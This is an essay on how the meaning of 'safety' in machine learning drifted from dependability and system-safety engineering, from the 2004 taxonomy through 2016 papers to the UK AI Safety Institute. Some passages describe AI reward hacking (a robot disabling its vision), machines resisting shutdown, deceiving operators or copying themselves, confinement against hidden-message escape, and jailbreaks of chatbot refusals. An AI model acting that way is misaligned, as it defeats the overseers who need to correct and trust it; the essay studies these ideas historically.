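# How the meaning of safety in machine learning moved away from dependability engineering

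## What safety means in dependability engineering

Dependability engineering is the study of when people can justifiably trust a computer system. Engineers in this field treat safety as one property among several, so a system can be safe without being reliable, or reliable without being secure. Machine learning researchers use the word far more broadly. "AI safety" now covers reliability, security, fairness, damage to users' wellbeing and the risk of catastrophes up to human extinction. Dependability engineers have themselves used "safety" in several senses, and we need to start from those to explain how so many concerns came under one name and whether the grouping has distorted what researchers work on and how they test their systems.

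The systems at issue are mostly trained models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from adjusting many numbers until their output fits a body of examples, rather than from instructions that somebody wrote. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, is one that its developer offers for many uses without fixing them in advance. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

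### The taxonomy of 2004

The vocabulary of dependability engineering grew out of work on machines whose parts kept breaking. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, operators of the first electronic computers coped with unreliable components by running a calculation twice and comparing the answers, or three times and taking the majority answer. The idea predates electronic computers. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* (Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, 2001) quotes an 1834 article in which Dionysius Lardner recommended giving the same calculation to "separate and independent computers", meaning people.

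In 1980 the IEEE Computer Society's committee on fault-tolerant computing and a working group of the International Federation for Information Processing set up a joint committee to settle the field's terms. Seven position papers followed in 1982, a synthesis by the French computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie in 1985, and a book in five languages in 1992. The fullest version is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), in which Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues revised the scheme and worked out how security fits into it.

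Laprie chose the word "dependability" to avoid the technical meanings already attached to words like "reliability" (Rushby, 1993, *Critical System Properties*). The engineers, too, wanted one name for a group of related concerns. They gave the group a separate name and kept the older words for the individual concerns.

The 2004 paper defines dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted", where service means the system's behaviour as its users perceive it. A second definition, which serves as a test, is that a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Dependability has five attributes, and a railway signal can illustrate each of them.

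- Availability is "readiness for correct service". The signal works when a train approaches.
- Reliability is "continuity of correct service". The signal goes on working without a break.
- Safety is "absence of catastrophic consequences on the user(s) and the environment". No failure of the signal causes a collision.
- Integrity is "absence of improper system alterations". Nobody, and no stray current, has changed the signal's settings improperly.
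- Maintainability is "ability to undergo modifications and repairs". A crew can mend the signal or upgrade it.

Security is not in the list because Avižienis and colleagues treat it as a combination of confidentiality (no unauthorized disclosure of information), integrity and availability. A secure system has all three, and each is judged by what is authorized, whereas safety is judged by consequences. A thief who copies a customer database breaches security without causing a catastrophe. Safety can also fail without an intruder, as when a worn relay holds a signal at green and endangers a train.

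Robustness, a term machine learning researchers use often, is a secondary attribute in this scheme. It means dependability with respect to external faults. A secondary attribute narrows the primary ones, such as availability and safety, to a particular class of fault or type of information. Whether a signal stays available in a lightning storm and whether it stays safe in one are both questions about robustness. A robustness test therefore supports a claim about safety only if the tester counted dangerous outcomes.

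### From fault to failure

The taxonomy describes how things go wrong as a chain from fault to error to failure. A fault is a cause, such as a bug, a worn component or a wrong command from an operator. It can lie dormant for years, but once activated it produces an error, which is a wrong internal state. Many errors have no effect because the program overwrites the bad value or never needs it. A failure occurs when an error makes the system's service depart from what it should be. The failure of a component is in turn a fault in the larger system around it. Attacks fit the same pattern. An intruder's action is an external fault, and it succeeds only if the system already contains an internal fault, which security engineers call a vulnerability.

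Avižienis and colleagues say a service fails when it departs from its specification, the description of what the system is meant to do, or when it complies with a specification that did not adequately describe the system's function. In an example from their 2001 report, a specifier forgets to describe a function and the developers faithfully build the system without it. Because of this fault in the specification, the service fails when a user needs the missing function. The drawback of this definition, which they admit in the 2004 paper, is that people may recognize such a failure only from its consequences and may disagree about whether it was a failure.

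The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows why the choice matters. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, describes the accident in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs unfolded and generated spurious signals, as expected. The onboard software treated those signals as a touchdown, which is how the software engineers had understood them, and shut off the descent engines too early. The legs and the software both met their requirements, so for Leveson no component failed. Under the 2004 definitions, the spacecraft as a whole did fail, because of a fault in its specification.

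Rushby raised a version of this objection in 1993, writing that the dependability school seemed to assume that the stated requirements were right, and so could not account for a system that works correctly and is still unsafe. Rushby also saw that counting unwritten requirements would solve this problem, and the 2004 wording does count them. The remaining difference is one of emphasis. Dependability engineers tend to respond to a bad specification by improving it, while safety engineers look directly for the outcomes they want to avoid. A general-purpose model has no complete specification, because nobody has fixed its uses.

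Engineers have four ways to break the chain. Fault prevention keeps faults out, for example through strict design rules or programming languages that reject certain mistakes. Fault tolerance keeps the service correct despite faults, as the voting computers did. Fault removal finds and corrects faults through testing, mathematical proof and maintenance. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain, how many will appear and their likely effects. Prevention and tolerance make the service trustworthy, while removal and forecasting give people grounds for trusting it. The four are used together because each is imperfect.

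In discussing forecasting, the 2004 paper uses "dependability benchmark" to mean a procedure for measuring how a system behaves in the presence of faults. A machine learning benchmark, by contrast, may consist only of questions and a way to score the answers. The paper also calls for test inputs that represent real use and a specification that names the expected faults and the environment. Engineers have other tools for tying a claim to its setting, notably the operational design domain, which states the conditions under which a system should work, and the safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe in that setting. For safety with respect to accidental design mistakes, the paper reports that specialists considered probabilistic evaluation unfeasible or its results not significant. Assessors therefore judged how carefully the developers had worked.

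### Two railway signals

The attributes can conflict. Avižienis and colleagues identify trade-offs between availability and safety, and between availability and confidentiality. Railway signalling is an example of the first. *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025), a strategy paper from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, says that signalling equipment fails to a safe condition by preventing train movements, which causes delays. The opposite is a wrong side failure, which Network Rail, the owner of the tracks, defines as a failure into an unsafe condition.

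An example with invented numbers shows how reliability differs from safety. Suppose failures occur at random at a constant rate λ. The standard formula for reliability, the chance that a signal runs for a time t without failing, is then R(t) = exp(−λt). Signal A sticks at red once per 1,000 hours on average and at green once per billion hours. Signal B fails once per 100,000 hours on average, but it always sticks at green.

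| | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures to red | 1 per 1,000 hours | none |
| Failures to green | 1 per 1,000,000,000 hours | 1 per 100,000 hours |
| Chance of no failure in 1,000 hours | exp(−1) ≈ 0.37 | exp(−0.01) ≈ 0.99 |
| Chance of no dangerous failure in 1,000 hours | exp(−0.000001) ≈ 0.999999 | exp(−0.01) ≈ 0.99 |

Signal A fails a hundred times as often as signal B, but signal B is about ten thousand times as likely to send a train into danger. The bottom row follows a definition in the 2001 report, where Avižienis and colleagues treat correct service and harmless failure as one safe state and measure the time until the system leaves it. They conclude that safety is "reliability with respect to catastrophic failures". Both rows use the same formula and differ only in which events they count, so it is easy to confuse reliability with safety, as critics say AI researchers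 do.

Greater reliability does not always increase safety, either. If engineers cut signal A's failures to red by a factor of ten, its reliability over 1,000 hours rises from 0.37 to 0.90, but its safety, shown in the bottom row, does not change. Cutting signal B's failures by the same factor would make it safer, because all of its failures are dangerous.

Software, like signal A, can be designed to be safe even when it is unreliable. Rushby, following Leveson, describes a program that checks the readings in a nuclear reactor and shuts the plant down if too many are out of bounds. A naive version starts by marking every reading as normal and then looks for bad ones, so if it stalls halfway, it may miss a bad reading. The better version starts by marking every reading as bad and clears each one only after checking it. If this version stalls, it shuts the plant down unnecessarily, so it is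 unreliable but safe.

On a real railway, a safe failure can still create danger. When a signal sticks at red, staff keep trains moving by switching to what the Office of Rail and Road calls degraded working, which relies on people following procedures and communicating well, with few engineering controls behind them. Signal A would cause about one period of degraded working per 1,000 hours. It remains safer than signal B only if fewer than about one in a hundred of these periods produces an equally dangerous mistake.

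Dangerous failures are also harder to count. A signal stuck at red is noticed because the trains stop. The regulator notes that when the equipment that detects trains misses one, discovery may depend on a signaller happening to look at the right part of a display at the right moment, and some events probably go unreported. Other dangerous failures are obvious. *Wrong side signalling failure at Wingfield*, from the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes an empty train that was running at 110 miles per hour on green signals on 26 October 2022 when it met a red one and could not stop in time. RAIB has since opened a preliminary examination of a wrong side failure in the newer European Train Control System, which occurred near Welshpool on 15 September 2026.

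The gap between the two properties also depends on whether the system has a safe state to fall back on, as a train does because it can stop. Rushby gives aircraft flight control as the classic case with no safe alternative to normal service. In such a system, safety mostly requires keeping the system working, so the dependability approach is a natural fit.

### Other engineering definitions of safety

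Safety was also the subject of a discipline separate from dependability engineering, called system safety, which grew up in the American military. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) traces it to the ballistic missiles of the 1950s. The Air Force had blamed most aircraft accidents on pilots, an explanation that could not apply to missiles. Within 18 months after a fleet of 71 Atlas F missiles became operational, four of them blew up in their silos. One of these accidents involved the counterweights of the silo's elevator. The designers had considered how to raise a fuelled missile for firing, but not how a crew would lower it again. The first time a crew tried, the missile dropped the last five feet. No part had worn out or broken beforehand; the fault was in the design. In June 1969 the Department of Defense issued MIL-STD-882, a standard that made system safety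 programmes mandatory for everything the department bought.

System safety is the discipline of finding and controlling hazards in a whole system, including its people and organizations. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. In Rushby's example of air traffic control, the accident to avoid is a mid-air collision. Controllers cannot ensure that pilots are alert, but they can control the hazard of two aircraft coming closer than, say, two miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. These definitions are not settled. Rushby defines risk by the severity of a hazard and the chance that it leads to an accident, and Ladkin, also a system safety specialist, argues from a simple example that the definitions of hazard and risk that Leveson collected do not work.

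Leveson counts destroyed property, a lost mission and environmental harm as safety losses, alongside death and injury. NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) lists the same losses.

Industry defines safety more narrowly. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic systems that carry out safety functions, from crane load indicators to railway signalling. In its guide to the standard, IEC (2004) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of physical injury or of damage to people's health, either directly or through damage to property or the environment. The guide gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. A hazard analysis establishes that when someone lifts the cover by 5 millimetres, the motor must cut out and the blade must stop within a second. A risk assessment then establishes how certain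 this has to be, given how badly the blade could injure an operator and how often operators lift the cover.

This definition depends on what counts as "unacceptable". That idea is central to William Lowrance's *Of acceptable risk* (1976), which has separate chapters on measuring risk and judging safety. On Lowrance's account, measuring risk is a job for science, and a thing is safe if people judge its risks to be acceptable. IEC 61508 keeps that division. It defines tolerable risk as risk that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society" (reproduced in Johnson, *IEC 61508 (Definitions)*). A machine can therefore become unsafe without changing, if the public becomes less willing to accept injuries. Engineers can inform that judgement, but Dulac, Marais and Leveson are surely right, in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), that engineers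 cannot settle it, since it involves moral and political questions.

Signal A is safer than signal B under all of these definitions, but they differ on whether the loss of the Mars Polar Lander was a safety matter. Under IEC's definition it was not, because nobody was hurt, although the guide allows engineers to use the standard for protecting equipment too. In system safety it was an accident because the mission was lost. The 2004 taxonomy is less clear. It defines a failure as catastrophic when the harm exceeds the benefit of normal service by orders of magnitude or is beyond comparison with it, and one could argue either way about a lost spacecraft. Rushby had already reported an objection to weighing harm against benefit, which is that elsewhere "safety" depends on how grave the consequences are, whatever the system's benefits.

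These definitions also differ on whether safety covers deliberate attacks. The 2004 taxonomy includes malicious faults as well as accidental ones, so under it, sabotage that causes a catastrophe is a failure of both safety and security. IEC 61508, as IEC described it in 2004, does not cover precautions against unauthorized people. Leveson gives the broadest definition in *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, a set of slides for a talk. She defines safety as the absence of losses, including intentional losses, damage to a company's reputation and a delayed product launch.

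Machine learning is therefore not the only field to define safety very broadly. Leveson, who gives the longest list of losses, is also the engineer who insists most firmly that safety and reliability are different properties. So a field can count more kinds of harm as safety matters and still keep safety separate from reliability.

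## How researchers brought separate concerns under one name, up to 2021

Most of the people who made "AI safety" the name of a research field did not start from these engineering definitions, though a few engineers did ask early on whether AI could be safe in their sense. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, call the challenge "not exactly new" and cite M. G. Rodd's 1994 work on safe AI in control systems. In their example, safety is a property of one function of one machine, a car's emergency braking system that uses machine learning to perceive the road. Engineers first identify a set of states in which the car is safe, and then have to show that emergency braking never takes the car out of that set. Rueß and Burton also mention security, privacy and fairness, but they call these "related dependability attributes", so they broaden Laprie's umbrella term, dependability, rather than "safety".

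### Safety from superintelligence

The phrase "AI safety" took hold among a different group, people worried about machines more intelligent than humans. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Yampolskiy and Fox proposed a new field, "AI Safety Engineering", for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI with roughly human-level ability or above. They argued that such a machine would probably improve itself beyond the human level, compete with people for energy and materials, and get round any rule meant to restrain it. The field's main task was therefore to build machines with "human-friendly values that they provably retain", even as they redesign themselves.

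As a stopgap, Yampolskiy and Fox discussed confining the machine and asking it only "safe questions". Suppose a scientist has devised two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to test, and asks the machine which to try first. The answer needs only one bit per option, which leaves little room for a hidden message. Bad advice would waste three years, but it could not be a trick to escape, because a human devised both cures and can test them unaided. The danger here is a machine that pursues its goals too well, rather than the broken part that a railway engineer usually worries about. Yampolskiy and Fox listed studies of adaptive software agents and proposals for confining a superintelligence as work already under way in their new field.

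*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces this line of thought back to I. J. Good, who predicted that intelligent machines would design still better ones in an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom continued it. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Fox was a research associate of the Singularity Institute, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2012. By August 2014, MIRI was using the name "AGI safety engineering" (MIRI, 2014).

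### Shared headings in 2015

A year later, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) discussed everyday problems alongside far-future ones. It gave examples of the research that an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures had called for. The paper grouped unemployment, liability for car crashes, autonomous weapons and privacy under the phrase "robust and beneficial", and divided the computer science research into four areas.

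- Verification: "Did I build the system right?"
- Validity: "Did I build the right system?"
- Security: how to prevent deliberate manipulation by unauthorized people.
- Control: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

The questions under verification and validity are standard in software engineering. Russell and colleagues explained that a verification proof shows that a system's behaviour will satisfy certain requirements if its environment satisfies certain assumptions. A system with such a proof can still do harm if the assumptions are false in the real world or the requirements are wrong. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible can keep dumping out its dirt and cleaning it up again. In the terms of the 2004 taxonomy, the instruction is a faulty specification.

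Russell and colleagues then applied the same four headings to machines that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Under security, their short-term concerns include software flaws such as the Heartbleed bug, and their long-term concerns include "containers" for an AI system that might do harm outside them. Under control, they move from the handover between a self-driving car and its driver to machines that might resist being switched off. Concerns about self-driving cars and superintelligence shared a set of headings before "AI safety" became the usual name for both.

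### Two definitions in 2016

Two papers in 2016 made "safety" a central term but used it quite differently. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, adopted the philosopher Niklas Möller's general definition of safety as minimizing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of outcomes bad enough to count as harmful. Risk is the expected harm when we know the probabilities, and epistemic uncertainty is our ignorance of the probabilities.

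Varshney argued that ordinary machine learning deals only with risk. A developer looks for the model h that minimizes the average loss over m training examples, (1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), where L measures the gap between the model's output h(xᵢ) and the right answer yᵢ. The training examples may not resemble the cases the model is later used on, and the developer may not know how they differ. L also usually measures only an abstract gap, not injury or other harm to people.

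Varshney put medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing in Type A, where mistakes can do serious harm and developers often lack representative data. Type B contains low-stakes uses, such as choosing news stories and transcribing speech, which in his view raise no safety issue.

Within Type A, however, the definition covers much more than physical injury. Engineers build in a safety factor, the ratio between the load a structure can bear and the load they designed it for. Varshney treated fairness as a similar factor, a limit on the ratio between the harm a model does to a protected group and the harm it does to others. (The paper sets a minimum of 4/5 for this ratio, which looks like a slip, because the four-fifths rule concerns favourable outcomes, such as being hired, and a limit on harm should be a maximum.) Varshney also called the disclosure of private data a safety issue.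 Fairness and privacy therefore came under "safety" through an engineering idea of harm, without any argument about superintelligence. In October, a follow-up paper, *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), applied the same definition to machines that act in the physical world, to decision-making and to data products.

In June, between those two papers, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, defined the subject as accidents, meaning "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design" of an AI system. They remarked that people in public discussions often called reducing the risk of such accidents "AI safety". They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot that learns by trial and error to maximize a score, its reward.

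- Avoiding negative side effects. The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Avoiding reward hacking. The robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, although it can seldom check with the owners.
- Safe exploration. While trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
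- Robustness to distributional shift. The robot uses habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

Amodei and colleagues sorted these problems by where the technical design went wrong. Side effects and reward hacking arise because the designers wrote down the wrong objective. Scalable oversight is a problem when the designers can judge the system's behaviour correctly but lack the resources to do so often. In safe exploration and distributional shift, the objective is right, but poor training data or a limited model causes problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the problems with real cases and finds aspects of those cases that frameworks like this one do not adequately address.

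Neither a deliberate attack nor a breach of privacy is an accident in this sense. Amodei and colleagues listed privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy under the heading "Related Problems in Safety". The heading is ambiguous because it puts these topics outside the paper's subject but seemingly inside the larger field of safety.

Amodei and colleagues also disagreed with Varshney about what could count as a safety experiment. One of their proposals was to train a speech recognizer to estimate its own uncertainty and test it on noisy and accented speech. Varshney had used speech transcription as an example of work where safety is not at stake. Amodei and colleagues saw it as a convenient way to study a weakness that could be dangerous in other systems. That is a sensible way to do research, but it lets a reliability result count as safety work when nobody has measured a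 dangerous outcome.

Researchers concerned with superintelligence were also drawing on a wider range of examples. In October 2016, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, collected reported failures of existing AI systems and extrapolated from them to future ones. They proposed using ideas from cybersecurity to improve AI safety. They judged safety failures in today's narrow systems to be about as serious as security failures, but expected failures of a general AI to be far more serious.

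### Several meanings at once

These papers did not settle the word's meaning. In 2018, Everitt, Lea and Hutter still treated AGI as a separate topic in their survey, *AGI Safety Literature Review*. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) describes AI safety as the search for technical solutions when a system's behaviour departs from its designers' intentions. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* defines it more broadly, to include "all possible dangers and harmful effects" of AI. Yet according to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), the field "focuses on long-term risks associated with the creation of AGI".

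*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, September 2021) offered a broader plan for the field. It defined the field as research "aimed at making the adoption of ML more beneficial", with an emphasis on long-term risks and on rare, extreme events, and divided it into four areas. Robustness means withstanding attacks and unusual events. Monitoring means detecting misuse, hidden functions and unexpected abilities. Alignment means building models that pursue human values, which are hard to specify. Systemic safety means using machine learning to reduce dangers in a system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks and poor decisions by political leaders.

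Amodei and colleagues had kept security separate from safety, but Hendrycks and colleagues included it, covering both the defence of models against attack and the defence of computers in general. They left privacy and fairness to neighbouring fields "for purposes of scope", but still included fairness under alignment, listing it with wellbeing among the values that a system should learn.

They also gave a reason for grouping such different work. They treated risk as the prevalence of a hazard multiplied by people's exposure to it and by the damage it does. If a floor is wet, a fan reduces the hazard by drying it sooner, a warning sign reduces exposure by keeping people off it, and a young adult who slips is likely to be hurt less than an elderly person. By analogy, systemic safety reduces the hazards around a system, monitoring reduces exposure to them, robustness makes the system less vulnerable,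 and alignment makes the system less hazardous. This explains how the parts fit together but doesn't limit what counts as safety, since almost any improvement could make the adoption of machine learning "more beneficial".

Hendrycks and colleagues took a broad view of safety but still distinguished it from reliability. They wrote that nuclear weapons are "a reliable and dependable technology" that became especially unsafe in the Cold War, when misunderstandings and political turbulence brought the world close to catastrophe. The example would also support Leveson's distinction between safety and reliability.

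### Two documents that rearranged the terms

Other writers did merge the properties that engineers keep apart. At the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, Leslie (2019) wrote *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for British public bodies. Leslie asks project teams to make their systems safe by pursuing four "technical objectives": accuracy, reliability, security and robustness. Fairness is a separate principle in the guide.

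Leslie's definitions of the individual terms, especially security, are close to those in the 2004 taxonomy, but the terms are arranged differently. Avižienis and colleagues put safety beside reliability, under "dependability", while Leslie puts reliability under safety. The guide calls a system reliable if it behaves exactly as its designers intended, and says this consistency "can establish confidence in the safety of a system". That is true only if the designers intended something safe. The guide addresses the severity of failures mainly under accuracy, where Leslie advises teams to give more weight to the more serious kinds of error. A team that skipped this advice could meet all four objectives without asking which of its system's failures would hurt someone.

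In *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, a survey of about 300 papers, Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) redefined dependability as a property of a single component. They defined it as a model's "ability to minimize test-time prediction error", which means making few mistakes on examples it did not see in training. They kept "safety" for whole systems, in line with standards such as IEC 61508, and complained that machine learning researchers often use the word loosely to mean resistance to attacks.

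The simplest version of this measure counts all mistakes equally, so it ignores how serious each one is. Suppose two models read railway signals from a camera on a train, and each is tested on 1,000 images. Model A makes 20 mistakes, all of which are green signals read as red. Model B makes 10, all of which are red signals read as green. Their error rates are 2% and 1%, so model B is more dependable by the new definition. If a needless stop is instead given a weight of 1 and running through a red signal a weight of 1,000, as Varshney's criticism of abstract loss functions would suggest, the average weighted error per image is 0.02 for model A and 10 for model B.

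Under the 2004 definition, which also counts severity, model B would not be dependable just because it makes few mistakes. Mohseni and colleagues would not call it safe either, because they leave that question to an analysis of the whole train. But they no longer had a word for what Laprie meant by dependability, and their survey narrowed "dependability" to something close to accuracy. Leslie's guide had used "safety" as the name for the group.

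### Krueger's account

The broadening was partly deliberate, according to the AI researcher David Krueger, who describes himself as a long-time member of the community that worries about human extinction. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, he writes that "AI safety" was adopted around 2015 in what he views as an effort "to legitimize" work on that risk by broadening it to include problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. He thinks the effort partly succeeded but also drew in researchers who did not work on extinction. Others then promoted "AI existential safety" to counter the dilution. "Alignment" was spreading as well, and Krueger called it the more popular term for technical work on existential risk in his 2021 doctoral thesis.

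Krueger was well placed to know, since Amodei and colleagues thank him for detailed feedback on their paper. Work on superintelligence also had a reputation problem. Burden and colleagues quote the astronomer Martin Rees, who placed two early writers on the subject "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". Russell and colleagues reported that critics had called their agenda "anti-AI", and vigorously rejected the charge.

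*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* fits Krueger's account but does not prove it. Amodei and colleagues wrote that one can discuss accidents without invoking extreme scenarios, and that invoking them can make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They expected their research to be useful against both short-term and long-term risks. One of them, Paul Christiano, had support from a grant programme of the Future of Life Institute, whose president was Max Tegmark. This shows that the authors had links to people concerned with long-term risk and chose a framing that would also appeal to others. They said they focused on practical problems because these allow experiments, and that may have been their real reason.

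Other evidence complicates this account. Yampolskiy and Fox were already writing of "AI safety research" in 2012, so the phrase did not begin in 2015, though its meaning may have broadened then. Burden and colleagues instead attribute the change in the field to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and the success of deep learning, which trains large neural networks. Both attracted researchers and money, and deep learning gave researchers real systems to experiment on. That could have broadened the field without anyone planning it. Varshney came to fairness and privacy through engineering ideas about harm, which also does not fit a campaign to legitimize work on extinction. Krueger is probably right about part of the community, but the claim about motive rests on his own testimony, given years later.

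### A changed meaning or a shared word

Machine learning researchers may have inherited the engineers' concept of safety and gradually widened it, a process psychologists call concept creep. Alternatively, two traditions may have used the same ordinary English word for different things and later met. If the first account were right, we would expect the founding papers to cite the engineers whose concept they were changing.

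| Paper | Engineering work it cites | Dependability taxonomy or Leveson? |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | Formal verification of software and control systems | Neither |
| Varshney | Möller and Hansson on the principles of engineering safety | Neither |
| Amodei and colleagues | Formal verification of aircraft collision avoidance and traffic control | Neither |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Frola and Miller on system safety in aircraft; a handbook on analysing failures | Leveson only |

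None of the four papers cites Avižienis or Laprie. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Leveson to support the point that engineers make most safety-critical decisions early in a project, but they do not take their definition of safety from her.

Missing citations are weak evidence by themselves, because researchers can borrow ideas without citing the source. The questions that Russell and colleagues asked about verification and validity came from software engineering, and Varshney's strategies, such as making a system fail safely, came from safety engineering. But Amodei and colleagues clearly saw two communities. They praised the existing community that studies "cyber-physical systems", machines that computers control, for its formal verification. They added that its work had not focused much on modern machine learning systems, for which formal verification is often not feasible. Since they saw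 these engineers as a separate community, they probably did not think they were revising the engineers' concept of safety.

The second reading therefore fits the founding papers better, although meanings also changed within each tradition. Writers on superintelligence extended "safety" from future machines to present-day accidents, and Hendrycks and colleagues extended it further. The first reading best fits Mohseni and colleagues, who knew the engineering standards, adopted the word "dependability" and gave it a new meaning. However, people who call for a return to the engineering meaning of safety are asking most machine learning researchers to adopt it for the first time.

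## How chatbots and governments widened the term after 2021

Up to 2021, most of the people who argued about what "AI safety" covered were researchers. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies had to decide what a chatbot with millions of users should refuse to say, and governments began founding institutes with "safety" in their names. Both extended the term to concerns that a railway engineer would not call safety. In 2025 the British and American governments dropped some of these concerns and removed "safety" from their institutes' names.

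### Harmless chatbots

*Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper from October 2023, describes how developers train a chatbot in two stages. First the model learns to predict the next word in millions or billions of documents, some of which contain slurs and stereotypes. Then the developer trains it on a smaller, carefully chosen dataset to bring its behaviour closer to what the developer and users want. In this second stage, developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers, then adjust the model towards the answers they prefer. One quality developers look for is "harmlessness". A harmless model refuses both to explain how to make a nerve agent and to write a racist joke.

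A safety engineer would see little in common between these two refusals, since one may prevent deaths and the other prevents an insult. But the developer produces both with the same training, and people call getting round either of them a "jailbreak". The government's paper calls such protections "safety features" and warns that others can remove them quite cheaply once a developer has released a model openly. Some evaluators want to test for both kinds of harm under one heading. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) cites a proposal by Zeng and colleagues that safety benchmarks should include offensive language, hate speech and sexual content.

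Online platforms already had "trust and safety" teams to handle offensive text, abuse, fraud and forbidden posts. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, traces the broad meaning of AI safety partly to these teams. In Albergotti's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024), she says that academics first defined the problem of safe algorithmic systems, that trust and safety teams built on their work, and that the definition was always broad. Albergotti, a technology journalist, writes instead that a small group worried about catastrophe used the phrase "AI safety" for most of the previous decade, while people who studied bias thought they worked in a separate field.

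Both accounts are partly right. Varshney had counted fairness as a safety matter in 2016, but the researchers who made "AI safety" the name of a field came from the group that Albergotti describes. Chatbots brought the two uses of "safety" into the same companies. Albergotti reports that Google, for example, moved 90% of its Responsible Innovation Team, an AI ethics group, into its Trust and Safety team. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024) describes how two internal bodies, the Responsibility and Safety Council and the AGI Safety Council, guide testing at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. The laboratory used the word "safety" for both the problems of current products and the future of superhuman machines, though it kept the two apart.

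Companies also had a commercial reason to care about unwelcome text. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, spoke to dozens of people who work on AI evaluation and reported in *Safety first?* (2024) that commercial incentives lead large technology companies to concentrate on performance and on safety issues that threaten their reputation, rather than on issues that might matter more to society. Offensive answers threaten a company's reputation because users can share screenshots of them. In March 2024, shortly after Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as Black, Albergotti wrote that decisions about which ethnicities an image generator should show counted as AI safety.

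### Bletchley and after

The British government's discussion paper for its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 groups the risks of the most capable general-purpose models under three headings.

- Societal harms include false information, lost jobs and bias.
- Misuse includes cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns and the design of biological or chemical weapons.
- Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The discussion paper calls the catastrophic version "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

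The paper also links the first heading to the last by suggesting that discrimination by a model "can be seen as a kind of alignment problem", because the developers did not intend it. By that reasoning, almost any software bug is an alignment problem. The government added that the overarching risk was a loss of trust in AI that would permanently deny people its benefits, so failing to adopt the technology also became a risk to manage.

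The summit's official agenda was narrower. The UK government said in its introduction to the event that the summit would focus on misuse and loss of control, and noted that other bodies, such as the OECD, were already working on other harms. According to the UK government's summary as chair, some participants suggested that societal risks might themselves pose an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality. The final declaration also mentioned human rights, fairness and privacy, and the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas objected that it stretched safety to cover nearly every value.

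In the same month the government published *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), its plan for a new public body that would test AI systems for "safety-relevant properties". The plan lists these properties in four groups.

- Capabilities relevant to misuse, such as making an attack easier for someone who wants to cause harm.
- Capabilities that might worsen societal harms, such as psychological effects, manipulation, biased output and discrimination.
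- "System safety and security", meaning how well a system's safeguards and its cybersecurity work.
- Abilities and tendencies that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving operators or copying itself without help.

Leveson and other engineers use "system safety" as the name of a whole discipline. In the institute's plan, it is one item in a list and refers mainly to whether a model's protections can withstand a determined user. The institute also says in the plan that it will not declare any system "safe". The plan therefore sets no threshold for when a system has enough of the many safety-relevant properties it lists, whereas the IEC's definition depends on a judgement of which risks are acceptable.

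Fearnley and Habli report that in 2023, before the summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that the government, its AI taskforce and the summit should all use an "expansive" definition of AI safety. Its proposed definition covered four types of harm: accidents, misuse, structural harms such as the erosion of democratic institutions, and "upstream" harms such as poor conditions for the workers who help build AI. Its examples of accidents included a self-driving car crash and a hiring algorithm that discriminates.

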